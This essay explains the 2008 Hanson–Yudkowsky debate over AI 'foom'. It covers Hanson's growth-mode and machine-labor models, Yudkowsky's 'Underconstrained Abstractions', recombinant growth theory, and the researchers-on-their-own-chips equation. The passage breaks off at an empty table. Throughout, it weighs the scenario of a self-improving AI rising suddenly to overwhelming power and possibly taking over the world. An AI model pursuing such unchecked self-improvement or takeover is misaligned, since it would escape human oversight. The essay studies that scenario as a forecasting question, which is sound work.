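# Yudkowsky's "Underconstrained Abstractions" and Hanson's Replies

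## The argument about growth history before the post

"Underconstrained Abstractions" is a short blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, published on 4 December 2008. It answers a rule of forecasting that Robin Hanson, an economist and professor at George Mason University, had proposed the day before. Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of very capable AI. Both wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog on errors of human judgment, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sponsored. In November and December 2008 they used it to argue about "foom", or hard takeoff, in which an AI rises very quickly from modest to overwhelming ability by improving itself. Carl Shulman and James Miller added guest posts, and MIRI later collected the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

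In "Setting the Stage", a post of 18 November, Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on: machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, its impact would be almost without precedent, and long-term historical trends were suggestive of the future "but not strongly so". Their largest disagreement was about the chance that a single hand-coded AI (one written by programmers rather than copied from a scanned human brain) would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. In the reply printed in the book, Yudkowsky credited the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good and did not comment on the 10% figure.

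Hanson attributed the gap between his view and Yudkowsky's to the abstractions each of them trusted. In this debate, an abstraction is a description that keeps some features of a thing and drops others, so that different things can be grouped for prediction. Hanson took his abstractions from the economics of growth.

### Hanson's growth modes

A decade earlier, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) had tried to describe 54 estimates of world economic output, reaching back to two million BC, with a small number of growth modes. A growth mode is a long period in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. Nobody measured output before the last century or two, so most of the series rests on population estimates, which the economic historian Brad De Long had converted into output.

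Hanson joined an old mode to a new one with the formula C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), where C is total output, x and y are the exponentially growing outputs of the two modes, and a sets how abruptly the new mode takes over. When a is 1, the outputs add. When a is large, total output is close to that of the larger mode, so the switch is nearly instant; when a is close to zero, the switch is slow. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labor, and 0.094 for the arrival of industry, which grew alongside farming and helped it. In the May 2000 revision of the paper, three modes joined this way missed the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for a single hyperbolic curve.

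| Growth mode | Start of dominance | Doubling time | Times the doubling time halved on entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 550 million BC | 34 million years | unknown |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 7.3 |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 7.9 |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | 7.2 |

The date for industry is late because the changeover was slow. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and on this fit growth was still speeding up toward a doubling every 6.3 years.

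The forecast comes from the last column. If the next mode halves the doubling time as often as one of the earlier three did, it will fall from 6.3 years to 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision is somewhat suspect because it rests on only three ratios. One of them compares the growth of brains with the growth of output, which Hanson admits are not directly comparable. The paper also contains a simpler model, a sum of four exponentials, which has almost the same average error (1.8%) but allows a next doubling time anywhere from 0.05 to 4 years. Hanson also tested both models by refitting them to the data up to 1900. The simpler model predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. Hanson's preferred model predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it placed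 the industrial transition around 2060. It did get the new doubling time nearly right, so the method seems to predict growth rates better than the timing of transitions. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, this time with a doubling time measured in days.

Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity*, a blog post from June 2008, gave the forecast in rounder numbers. Hanson used "singularity" for any jump to a faster growth mode and counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. He thought another might be overdue. It would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to month.

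Hanson gave the same range, a week to a month, in an IEEE Spectrum article that month, *Economics Of The Singularity*, deriving it from a speedup of between 60 and 250 times over the present 15-year doubling. But dividing 15 years by those numbers gives three months to three weeks. Getting a week to a month requires starting from the 6.3-year figure in the older paper. Hanson added that we would be "fools if we confidently expected all patterns to continue", though also foolish to ignore them. On the blog, he remarked that the magazine's opening was a bit too bold, since the last draft had said only that such a break "may" come.

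Hanson disagreed with foom about who would get the gains, not about whether growth could be very fast; he himself envisaged an economy that doubles every fortnight. In *Outside View of Singularity* he wrote that early adopters of each new growth mode seemed to have won a smaller advantage than those of the mode before, and he gave three reasons. Fewer generations now fit into one doubling time, so a head start of a given fraction of a doubling is worth less. People can copy an insight, whereas earlier lineages could spread one only by displacing their rivals. Economies also depend on one another more. Britain, for example, began the industrial revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe. Hanson therefore expected moderate inequality from the next transition, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

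### Optimizers that did not redesign themselves

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was plotting the wrong quantity. In "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", dated 23 June 2008, he described natural selection and human thought as optimization processes, which find very small targets in a very large space of possibilities. A working car is such a target, since almost every other arrangement of its parts would not drive. He then separated the thing that does the optimizing (the meta level) from the things it produces (the object level). Natural selection produces cats, for example, which do not redesign it in turn. Engineers produce better tools with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. The few exceptions, such as sex, which changed how selection itself works, are simple. So in his account, optimizers have worked at a constant rate through history, and their products have piled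 up faster and faster only because one invention opens the way to others.

An AI able to rewrite its own code would end that arrangement, because each improvement could raise its power to make the next. Yudkowsky described this as taking the graph of optimization in against product out and folding it in on itself. He therefore thought it made no sense to give a single forecast for "the next big innovation" regardless of what it was. A series of drugs that each added five IQ points might bring the economy's doubling time to something like seven years, but there would be no reason to expect a doubling time of one month from a self-improving AI that thought millions of times faster than a person.

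Hanson's objection, which carries the same date, treated this as a theory with consequences for the past. If growth rates depend most on what kind of optimizer is at work, less on changes to its inner workings, and least on ordinary inventions, then the greatest accelerations should coincide with the start of natural selection and of human culture, and the next greatest with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson could not find that pattern. Of the five main events in the early fossil record, perhaps two were changes to the workings of selection and none was a new optimizer. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry had sped up growth by similar factors, although on Yudkowsky's scheme the arrival of humans should have had a much larger effect than the other two. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming but can hardly have caused it, since few people could write and what they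 wrote did not help anyone grow food. Hanson added that an AI able to change its own workings would not necessarily know how to change them usefully.

This was a good test to propose. Yudkowsky first responded that Hanson had overinterpreted him, and that he had not had farming in mind when he thought of major innovations. He gave a fuller answer on 21 November in "Observing Optimization", where he argued that output and population are poor measures of how fast a process is finding better designs. For example, a new kind of wolf that spends 10% more energy a day and hunts 20% better will replace the old kind, but if the supply of prey is fixed, there will be fewer wolves afterwards. Hanson was not persuaded. He said that if history could not test Yudkowsky's abstractions, Yudkowsky needed some other body of data to justify much confidence in them. Yudkowsky replied that this depended on how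 heavily he relied on them, since predicting a doubling time takes a much closer fit than asking whether takeoff would be smooth.

That seems fair, but if so many complications stand between optimization and output that the growth record cannot count against the theory, the record also cannot do much to support it.

### The weak inside view

By then the two were arguing openly about method. Hanson had borrowed a distinction from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo between an inside view, which forecasts from the details of the case at hand, and an outside view, which forecasts from the statistics of similar cases. In "The Weak Inside View" (18 November), Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of case. If every part behaves in a precisely known way, as with a moon rocket, one can calculate an outcome nobody has seen before. If a project resembles many earlier ones and planners tend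 to be too hopeful, it is better to forecast from how the earlier ones turned out. But if the underlying causes have themselves changed, past cases help little, because people will only argue about which of them count as similar. For this third kind he proposed the weak inside view, which means reasoning about the causes and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only when the support heavily favors one side.

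Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which the debaters took to happen every eighteen months. He would not bet against someone who in 2008 extended the trend to 2015. But he objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligence, because human engineers had produced the trend and all the data came from brains running at one speed. If better-designed minds running a million times faster replaced those engineers, he thought progress ought to accelerate. He would not say by how much, or even that the curve would still be exponential.

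Yudkowsky then asked Hanson how surprising it would be if the sequence of growth modes stopped, or if the next one was too fast or too slow. Hanson gave a probability of 1/4 to 1/2 that the series would not continue roughly as it had, which made it "only one or two bits of surprise", like getting one or two heads in a row. So Hanson was never defending a law of history, and criticisms that assume he was don't address his argument. Still, the concession supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to, because the series could also fail if growth slowed down, or if the next mode was faster than forecast but spread widely. Neither would be a lone machine taking over. Hanson went on to ask for the analysis that led Yudkowsky to predict that particular outcome.

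### Hammers and boundaries

The next day, in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), Hanson challenged Yudkowsky's contrast between "surface" analogies and reasoning about deep causes. He argued that no feature is deep or shallow in itself, and that an abstraction should be judged by whether it suits the purpose. His example was a hammer. You would consider its length, head mass and recoil to judge how much energy it delivers, its volume and mass to judge how hard it is to carry in a tool kit, and its texture and color balance to judge whether it would look good on a wall. Grouping it with a mask because their textures match would be silly for packing a bag but right for decorating a room. Hanson claimed that the study of innovation and economic growth supplied suitable abstractions for the creation of machine minds, and that by those abstractions, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry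 were relevantly similar.

Yudkowsky answered on 20 November with *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008). He described an abstraction as a boundary around possible things and an instruction to lump them together when predicting. To use the one word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI, he argued, was therefore "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He thought Hanson's hammer example did not help, because every item on Hanson's list assessed the hammer directly, and none drew a new conclusion about it by grouping it with very different things. Even the tool-kit case depended on causal reasoning. Hanson had named volume and mass as what mattered, but anyone who pictures packing a thin ten-foot pin sees that shape matters too, and redraws the boundary. Yudkowsky wanted the same done for the growth modes. He asked what picture of causes had led Hanson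 to group farming with AI, and whether it was only that both were "things that do sudden growth speedups".

The charge of near-circularity is strong, but it also applies to Yudkowsky, whose grouping assumes just as much in advance by treating the dawn of life as the only event comparable to self-improving AI. Hanson replied that his abstractions were not an arbitrary list of events, because they came from economics. Economists had long studied systems whose capacity depends mainly on knowledge, and Yudkowsky's scenario was a sudden speedup in such a system. Thousands of researchers had "vetted" these economic concepts over decades, by which Hanson meant that they had tested them against data and rival concepts. Yudkowsky had developed his concepts himself, and few others had yet used them.

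### "Test Near, Apply Far"

On 3 December Hanson turned this defense into a general rule. "Test Near, Apply Far" opens with a question companies ask him, whether prediction markets can forecast distant topics. Hanson says they can, but that doubts about the method are better settled by making many similar forecasts over a short time and comparing the results with those of other methods. Likewise, he says, someone with a theory of how Einstein made his great insights should test it on ordinary insights, since there are few Einsteins and we know little about them. And someone who proposes that a new kind of matter fills the voids of the distant universe should ask where nearby we could find or make some.

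Hanson's reason in all three cases was that new theories and abstractions are "way too easy" to generate. Any number of them can divide up the world, but only a few give insight that others do not. We need data to tell which ones do, and we have plenty of data only about familiar things. He concluded that we should think about unfamiliar things using concepts that have already worked on familiar ones: "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." Hanson did not name Yudkowsky, but after their two weeks of argument about untested optimization concepts, there was little doubt that the rule applied to those concepts.

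In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky tested the rule against a known case by asking how Hanson would have handled the advent of human intelligence using only abstractions that could have been tested before it happened. He also asked whether anyone could have used the advice to foresee the recent financial crisis. Hanson addressed only the first question. He wrote that it was very hard to say what evidence would have been "near" for hypothetical creatures who knew the Earth's history before humans, and that some such creatures "may well not have had enough to do a decent job".

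So the rule could have failed on an event that both men put among the largest in history. Hanson could accept that and keep the rule, since it is for choosing which concepts to trust and doesn't guarantee that those concepts will always be enough. A creature that invented the right concept in advance would still have had no good way to tell it from the many wrong ones. But this reply leaves open what a forecaster should do when the tested concepts are not enough, or when several of them pass the nearby tests but give different predictions about the far case. Yudkowsky took up the second problem the next day.

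## What "Underconstrained Abstractions" argues

Yudkowsky wrote "Underconstrained Abstractions" to argue against "Test Near, Apply Far", in which Hanson had advised using only concepts that already work on familiar cases. Yudkowsky's examples are Moore's Law, a theory of economic growth, and the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast of AI. He never mentions Hanson's growth modes, so the post applies to them only by implication.

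Yudkowsky did not object to testing itself, and said he used checkable concepts when he could. For example, he had claimed that natural selection did not run into diminishing returns on brain size, which anyone could check against the abilities of big-brained and small-brained animals. But he regarded this as one method among several, and he thought a forecaster could pass Hanson's test too easily. He had been giving several separate reasons why an AI's growth might suddenly steepen. If he dropped all of them except the steep rise in ability from chimpanzees to humans, he could sound as if he was dealing in historical fact, since human evolution has already happened.

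Yudkowsky argued that the facts which "verify" one abstraction may verify its rivals equally well. He thought this happened least with highly regular things like atoms and most with things produced by many moving parts. Even a forecaster who has picked the right abstraction can go wrong, because there may be more than one way to apply it to the future.

An economy is about as complex as anything people try to forecast, so the point applies to Hanson's growth modes. Hanson's 1998 paper even contains an example, since two of its models fit the past almost equally well but give very different ranges for the next doubling time.

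### Ideas three at a time

Yudkowsky's economic example came out of an earlier exchange. On 24 November, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he had written that economists seemed to treat productivity gains as something "black-box engineers and scientists" supply from outside the model, and he invited correction. A commenter named Jon pointed him to endogenous growth theory, which explains those gains from within the model. Hanson recommended a 1998 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman and a 2006 extension, apparently by Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel. Yudkowsky retracted his claim and began reading. Ten days later he reported on "the seminal literature" without naming a paper, but he used the phrase "recombinant growth", so he almost certainly meant Weitzman's model.

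In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), Weitzman treated new ideas as recombinations of old ones, much as a research station crosses existing plants to get better varieties. In the version Yudkowsky described, researchers combine N existing ideas three at a time, which gives N!/(3!(N − 3)!) possible new ideas. That is 161,700 combinations for 100 ideas and 166,167,000 for 1,000. Nobody could explore them all, so growth depends on the number of explorers rather than the supply of ideas.

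Suppose researchers can try only 1,000 combinations a year. 100 ideas might give 161,700 combinations because they combine in threes, 4,950 because they combine in pairs, or 5,000 because each idea leads to fifty others. Researchers try 1,000 in every case, so growth is the same if the same share of them succeed. A good fit to past growth therefore supports only the claim that there are more ideas than people to exploit them. Yudkowsky thought economists should make only that claim and leave out the formula.

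The formulas give different answers only when exploring becomes fast. If researchers could make a million trials a year, they would run out of pairs after 4,950 trials and of threes after 161,700. Self-improving AI might make research that fast, so the choice of formula would begin to matter in a case for which there are no data.

The economics supports Yudkowsky on long-run growth. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, write Weitzman's model for combinations of any size m. The stock of useful ideas, A, grows at the rate sY/Φ(A), where Y is output, s is the share of output that goes to research, and Φ(A) is the expected cost of one more useful idea. That cost depends on m at first, but approaches 1/π′(0) as A grows. Here π is the chance that an untried combination proves useful, as a function of the money spent on it, and π′(0) is the rate at which that chance rises as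 spending increases from zero. The limit doesn't depend on m, so combining ideas in pairs or in threes leads to the same long-run growth rate. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, made much the same complaint as Yudkowsky, writing that combinatorics plays "essentially no formal role" in Weitzman's growth rate and that this was "somewhat disappointing and puzzling".

Earlier in the process, the formula does matter. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article on the research review site New Things Under the Sun, works through a case with 100 starting ideas in which 1% of pairs prove useful. The first round of research yields 49 new ideas and the next yields 61. Growth looks roughly exponential until the fifth round, when there are 1.6 million untried pairs, but in the sixth there are 153 million. If each trial costs $1 million, the whole output of the United States in 2020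 would pay for 21 million trials a year. The supply of combinations therefore limits growth until the sixth round, when money becomes the limit. Combining ideas in threes would have produced a different early history, so the past could test the formula in principle. But many other models, including Hanson's growth modes, also produce a long slow period followed by an explosion.

### How good the ideas are

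Yudkowsky also doubted that the model fitted the facts. He had friends in venture capital who "would laugh like hell" at the notion that really good ideas are in unlimited supply, and he suggested that the quality of ideas should follow "some kind of Gaussian or power-law" distribution. Outstanding ideas are rare under both, but much rarer under a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, than under a power law.

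Economists had already thought of this. Jones repeats a story that when Paul Romer presented such calculations at an early seminar, George Akerlof agreed that the number of combinations was huge but asked whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream. A year before Weitzman's paper, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) modeled researchers as drawing new techniques at random from a probability distribution. Because they use only the best technique found so far, improvements get harder to find. The model produces steady exponential growth only if the number of draws grows exponentially and the distribution is Pareto (a power law), at least among the best ideas. Hanson had also proposed a power law in the comments on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, with many insights of narrow use and a few of very wide use. Yudkowsky underestimated the literature on this point, though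 he had asked readers to correct him if he did.

Jones later showed that a bell curve of idea quality can also produce steady exponential growth. Outstanding ideas are rare under a bell curve, so the best of K draws improves very slowly as K grows. For the exponential distribution, where outstanding ideas are similarly rare, the best draw rises in proportion to the logarithm of K. If K grows exponentially, productivity rises by equal steps and its growth rate falls toward zero. But if researchers evaluate every combination of N ingredients, K is 2ᴺ and its logarithm is proportional to N, so steady exponential growth in N produces steady exponential growth in productivity.

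So a power law with relatively few draws and a bell curve with an astronomical number of them can produce the same smooth growth. This is a better example of underconstraint than the one Yudkowsky used, because Weitzman's formula doesn't affect the long-run answer. The distribution of ideas is essential to both of these models, and we still can't tell from the growth record which model is right.

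Other data might distinguish the two models. In Kortum's model each success is a large proportional gain, so growth needs only a constant number of valuable ideas a year. In Jones's the gains are small, so the number of valuable ideas has to rise exponentially. Jones argues that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which favors his combinatorial model. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, since Kortum had set out partly to explain why patenting had stayed roughly constant for decades, and a patent may not mean the same thing in every period. Still, it supports Hanson's position that growth economists found a way to test the two models against each other, because that is the kind of work he meant by vetting.

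### Three readings of Moore's Law

The example of Moore's Law is closer to what the two men were arguing about. One can treat the transistor counts behind it as a function of calendar time, or "how far the planets have spun in their orbits", as Yudkowsky put it. One can also treat them as the result of investment in factories and research, in which case they show diminishing returns if that investment grew even faster than computing power. Or one can treat them as the result of human researchers thinking at whatever speed human brains run.

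The counts can't show which of these readings is right, because the years, the spending and the hours of human thought all increased together. The readings lead to different predictions once the researchers themselves run on chips. Suppose these researchers think twice as fast as before. If progress depends on calendar time, the next doubling still takes eighteen months. If it depends on thought, the next doubling takes nine months, and the researchers can then move to the new chips and speed up again. If it depends on investment, there is no single answer, because faster researchers may still have to wait for someone to pay for and build a factory.

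Yudkowsky asked whether the previous fifty years would really have followed the same timetable if the researchers had been running on the latest chips throughout. He thought that assumption even sillier than a financial model with no way to ask what happens when real estate prices fall, a topical comparison in December 2008. His question rules out calendar time as the cause, though few people would defend that view anyway. It leaves open the harder problem of how much progress came from thought and how much from money and equipment. Yudkowsky admitted that an explanation based on thought might seem hard to verify, since nobody has watched a chimpanzee try to work in a chip laboratory. He preferred it because of what he believed about causes, which is the weak inside view again, and Hanson could still ask what had tested those beliefs.

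### Moravec's forecast

Yudkowsky complained that futurists describe at length the past events that support their abstractions and then "just assume a single application forward". His example was Moravec, who estimated in *Mind Children* (1988) that a computer running 10 trillion calculations per second might do the whole job of a human brain. Yudkowsky said Moravec spent much less time on whether an AI would need as much computing power as a brain, or whether AI should be expected to arrive with the first supercomputer of that size. Yudkowsky wrote that, by these calculations, AI was due at about the time of his post. Supercomputers had by then become even larger than Moravec predicted, so a shortage of hardware did not explain why AI had not arrived.

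This is a little unfair to Moravec, whose book put human equivalence forty years away, in 2028. The date near 2008 is for when somebody with ten million dollars could buy a machine of the brain's capacity. But hiring a person costs much less than that, so there would be little reason to use such a machine, and the later date allows time for the hardware to become cheap. The correction helps Yudkowsky's argument. The same estimate of the brain and the same trend in computing give dates twenty years apart, depending on the price of the machine the forecaster has in mind, and more data on past chips would not have settled which price to use.

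### Disjunctions and antipredictions

Yudkowsky ends the post by asking what other "tricks" a forecaster can use if it isn't enough to find abstractions that fit the available data. He answered on 9 December in "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc." He tried to ask whether anything ruled out each possibility, instead of asking which one would happen. He also favored disjunctions, meaning arguments in which any one of several reasons is enough. In an example he took from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, lawyers avoid telling a jury that the defendant killed either to hide an embezzlement, or out of jealousy, or in revenge for a blocked promotion. Listing alternatives sounds weak, although three possible motives make it more probable that the defendant was the killer.

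As a further check, Yudkowsky tried to compress each reason to T-shirt length, to make sure it did not depend on many details all being true. He gave three slogans for a hard takeoff. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, what happens when computers do the research? Humans have brains much like those of chimpanzees but are far more powerful, so power must rise steeply between the two. And humans have only four times a chimpanzee's brain volume, whereas an AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware. He thought a hard takeoff could happen even if only one of these were true.

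Relying on several abstractions is a sensible response to underconstraint, since the forecast can still be right if one of them fails. How much this helps depends on how independent they are. If three independent arguments each have a 20% chance of being right, there is a 49% chance that at least one is. If all three must be right or wrong together, the chance stays at 20%. Yudkowsky's three arguments are not independent. Two of them rest on the same comparison with chimpanzees, and someone who thinks humans owe their success mainly to accumulated culture would discount both. All three assume that an AI could keep turning more computation into better designs without sharply diminishing returns.

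An antiprediction is a claim that sounds bold only because people give too much weight to a small part of the possibilities. Yudkowsky's example was a man who told a reporter that his chance in a lottery was fifty-fifty, because "either I win or I don't". Telling him that he won't win is an antiprediction. Yudkowsky argued similarly that if an AI on two-gigahertz processors fooms at all, it will probably do so in fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential operations (about six days) or more than 10¹⁹ (about 160 years), because the range between them is not very wide. In the second case, a faster AI would overtake the slow one. He called this "a pretty naive version" of the argument.

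The calculation is naive because we can't count equally likely outcomes for takeoffs, as we can for a lottery machine whose workings we know. Yudkowsky counted in powers of ten, from the Planck time (an extremely short interval) to the age of the universe. That range covers about 61 powers of ten, and the four he treated as improbable are 7% of it. If the scale runs from an hour to a thousand years, the same four take up more than half. If one counts in ordinary years instead, a takeoff of less than a week has almost no chance. The choice of scale is an abstraction too, and there are no past takeoffs to constrain it.

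Hanson had already objected to an earlier version of this argument in "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", posted on 4 December. He imagined a business that studies many models of demand for its product and finds that almost all of them predict either very slow or very fast growth. The business then asks for a million dollars, arguing that even a small chance of fast growth justifies the investment. Hanson thought we should be skeptical, since very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, however much of the "abstract model space" the fast cases occupy. Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google exist, so there is no universal law against such growth. Hanson answered that he had claimed only that finding models with explosions in them is weak evidence about whether one will happen, not that nothing explodes. His point seems right to me as a criticism of the method, though the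 record of business ventures is evidence about AI only for someone who already groups the two together.

Yudkowsky also described checking his own confidence by asking himself what he thought he knew, why he thought he knew it, and whether he was worried about having to write an excuse if events went the other way. Such questions can keep a forecaster from claiming too much. But when two abstractions fit the same data, the questions can't show which one is right, and Yudkowsky did not claim that they could. He wrote that an antiprediction with several simple arguments behind it left him "slightly less nervous about departing the rails of vetted abstractions".

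## Hanson's replies and the two growth models, December 2008

Hanson replied in the comments by asking what Yudkowsky wanted to conclude from the fact that a well-known growth model was unrealistic and only loosely connected to data. He asked whether the whole field was useless as a source of abstractions, or just no better than Yudkowsky's own. Yudkowsky said that endogenous growth theory might be perfectly good economics and that he had used it only as an example of underconstraint. He thought Hanson should check his own abstractions for the same fault. He added that a model that is standard for one question can be wrong for another. An economist who studies a society spending its usual share of income on research doesn't much need to know how ideas would scale if research became very cheap.

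This is a reasonable answer, but it gives no grounds for preferring Yudkowsky's abstractions. Hanson then asked for the evidence behind one of them, namely any literature showing that natural selection had not run into diminishing returns on brain size. He said that if the result was new, it looked publishable, though a journal would want more analysis. Yudkowsky didn't know whether anyone had studied the question. He pointed out that human brains are four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and doubted that the increase had taken a thousand times the selection pressure that produced the chimpanzee brain. Hanson replied that a factor of four was "far from sufficient".

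Hanson was right that this comparison alone can't rule out diminishing returns. Returns diminish when each extra unit of input adds less than the last, so ruling that out takes at least three points on the curve and a scale for measuring ability. Chimpanzees and humans supply only two points, and there is no agreed scale. The comparison does show that two species can differ greatly in what they achieve without differing as greatly in brain volume.

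Hanson also objected to the word "verify", which he called a very high standard. He had asked only that researchers "vet and validate" an abstraction. The distinction weakens Yudkowsky's post a little, because data that can't verify any one abstraction may still help researchers rule out the worse ones, even if more than one remains.

Yudkowsky then asked whether Moore's Law would have gone differently if the computers of 1970 had been able to run a human-equivalent researcher in real time, and which vetted abstractions Hanson was using to decide. Hanson pointed to his unpublished paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998) as an early, crude attempt at a promising approach. Yudkowsky read it and complained that it never considered minds faster than human ones. He asked how many new assumptions one could add to a standard model before it became "unvetted", and whether Hanson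 could state his criterion "aloud for all to hear". He feared that without a stated criterion, the rule would exclude only those models that reached the wrong conclusions.

Hanson gave no such criterion. He told another commenter that vetting was a matter of degree, and that a forecaster's confidence should depend on how well tested an abstraction is and how far the new case is from the cases it was tested on. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't remove Yudkowsky's worry, because people can judge that distance differently depending on which conclusion they like.

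### More researchers or faster ones

Hanson defended his paper by arguing that the simplest economic models use a single quantity of labor, which combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. A model that varies only the speed of thought therefore assumes everything else about the workforce stays the same.

Yudkowsky thought the mistake was lumping these together. He called it a "thoroughly vetted truth" of software management that a hundred times as many people do not achieve as much as the original group would in a hundred times as many years. Each generation of scientists builds on the best ideas of the last. Extra scientists may improve the best ideas of a generation, but extra time allows more generations.

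Yudkowsky then argued that someone with chips a hundred times faster could run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many researchers, or do some mixture of the two, and would choose whatever gave the quickest progress. So the benefit has to be at least as large as the benefit from speed alone. This works for researchers, but he described the result as equivalent to speeding up time a hundredfold, which would also require experiments and factories to run a hundred times faster. Hanson conceded that a model could reasonably let research labor depend on the workers' speed in its own way, but not that it could leave out everything else.

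### Feedback loops in ordinary growth

In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", the post that compared foom to a hopeful business forecast, Hanson also disputed the importance of recursion, Yudkowsky's word for a new feedback loop in which a process's output improves the process. Growth economists know of many cases where one kind of growth makes another easier. Cheaper transport, for example, lets people trade over larger areas and specialize more, and some of them specialize in improving transport. Hanson accepted that growth had accelerated over human history, but mostly in the jumps between growth modes, so he expected another jump rather than continuous acceleration.

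Yudkowsky replied that he meant a new loop running from the end of a chain of optimizers back to the design of one near its start, as when minds, instead of evolution, design minds. Hanson said his transport loop was also new. By then they needed a mathematical way to describe how strong a loop was.

### Hanson's model: cheap machine labor

Hanson's 1998 paper starts from a standard equation for total output:

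Y = A · Lᵅ · Kᵝ · Mᵞ

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input, so 1% more labor raises output by about α%. Hanson changed the standard model by letting L be the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. He assumed that the human population and general technology grow at fixed rates, that computer prices fall at a fixed rate, and that firms can build machine workers as fast as they want.

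While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, and computers raise wages by making people more productive. Once a machine worker earns as much for its owner as an ordinary computer would, investors build both, and the supply of labor no longer depends on the birth rate. Wages then fall along with the price of computers, though people who own a fixed share of the capital can still get richer.

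Let a be the growth rate of technology, h that of the human population, and p the rate at which computer prices fall. Output grows at (a + αh + γp)/(1 − β − γ) before the change and at (a + (α + γ)p)/(1 − β − α − γ) after it. Hanson set α to 0.25, β to 0.5 and γ to 0.02. He assumed that technology grows 1% a year, population grows 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35%. With these values, growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year, and the economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. If some jobs remain open only to humans, so that human labor keeps an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months.

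These are large effects for a model that Hanson designed to be conservative, but the growth is still much slower than the doubling every week to month that he expected in 2008 from his growth modes. The forecast from that historical work had become much faster between versions. An early version, which he cited in the 1998 paper, gave a median forecast of one to two years per doubling, starting around 2025.

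In all these cases, the rate of technical progress is set outside the model, as Yudkowsky complained. But he overlooked a short section in which Hanson tries learning by doing, where technology improves with experience. In that version, general technology rises as a power φ of all the output ever produced, and computer prices fall as a power ψ of all the computers ever used. Setting φ to 0.23 and ψ to 0.89 reproduces the familiar 16-year doubling time. If machines then take over enough work to lower the exponent on human labor from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth is no longer possible and the growth rate rises without limit.

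One version of Hanson's own model explodes once machines have taken over 4% of labor's share. Hanson set this version aside to "remain conservative". He had also said that he assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together to avoid faster-than-exponential growth. These choices were legitimate for a paper meant to show that even cautious assumptions have dramatic consequences. But because Hanson chose the assumptions to produce steady growth, the steady growth in the paper's main results is no evidence that growth would stay steady.

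### Yudkowsky's model: researchers on their own chips

Yudkowsky published his model on 5 December 2008 in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, which begins with a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the payments. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but his total earnings still rise in a straight line, now by $100,500 a year. To get exponential growth, he has to keep reinvesting. One can test for a strong loop by imagining that the man unexpectedly receives $10,000 and asking whether his later earning rate would rise much.

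Yudkowsky applied the test to the chipmaker Intel by asking what would happen if its engineers had to use computers from 1998, or received sealed ones from 2018. He guessed that the eighteen-month doubling time would become nineteen months with the older computers and seventeen with the newer ones, which would mean that faster chips did little to speed up chip design. He invited anyone from Intel to correct him, and Jed Harris, who had run an AI laboratory in Intel's process engineering division, did. Harris thought the rate of progress was probably close to proportional to computing power, because engineers relied on physical simulations to make circuits smaller. He estimated that computers from ten years ahead would make design cycles hundreds of times faster, though he cautiously assumed they would have no effect on the development of manufacturing processes. Yudkowsky thanked him and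 said he'd had no idea that Intel depended so heavily on such simulations.

Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers, and everyone else, were uploads, meaning human minds running as software on the chips that their own factories make. Let s be the speed of computers and choose units of time so that Moore's Law is s = eᵗ. As he had argued the day before, the same history fits the rule that speed depends on y, the amount of research time the engineers have experienced. Uploads experience time at a rate set by the speed of their chips, so

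dy/dt = s = eʸ

Dividing by eʸ and integrating gives e⁻ʸ = C − t, so y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant. As t approaches C, the logarithm falls without limit and y goes to infinity, which means the researchers would complete an infinite amount of work by time C.

Yudkowsky also described the process in steps. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the series adds up to 36 months. The equation gives an earlier date, 18/ln 2 or about 26 months, because the researchers speed up continuously as the chips improve instead of waiting for each full doubling. On the equation, the first doubling takes 13 months.

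Whether an explosion follows depends on how quickly research improves the chips, as the solutions below show. They omit constants that only change the starting point.

| Computer speed after research time y | Research time experienced by date t | Result |
|---|---|---|
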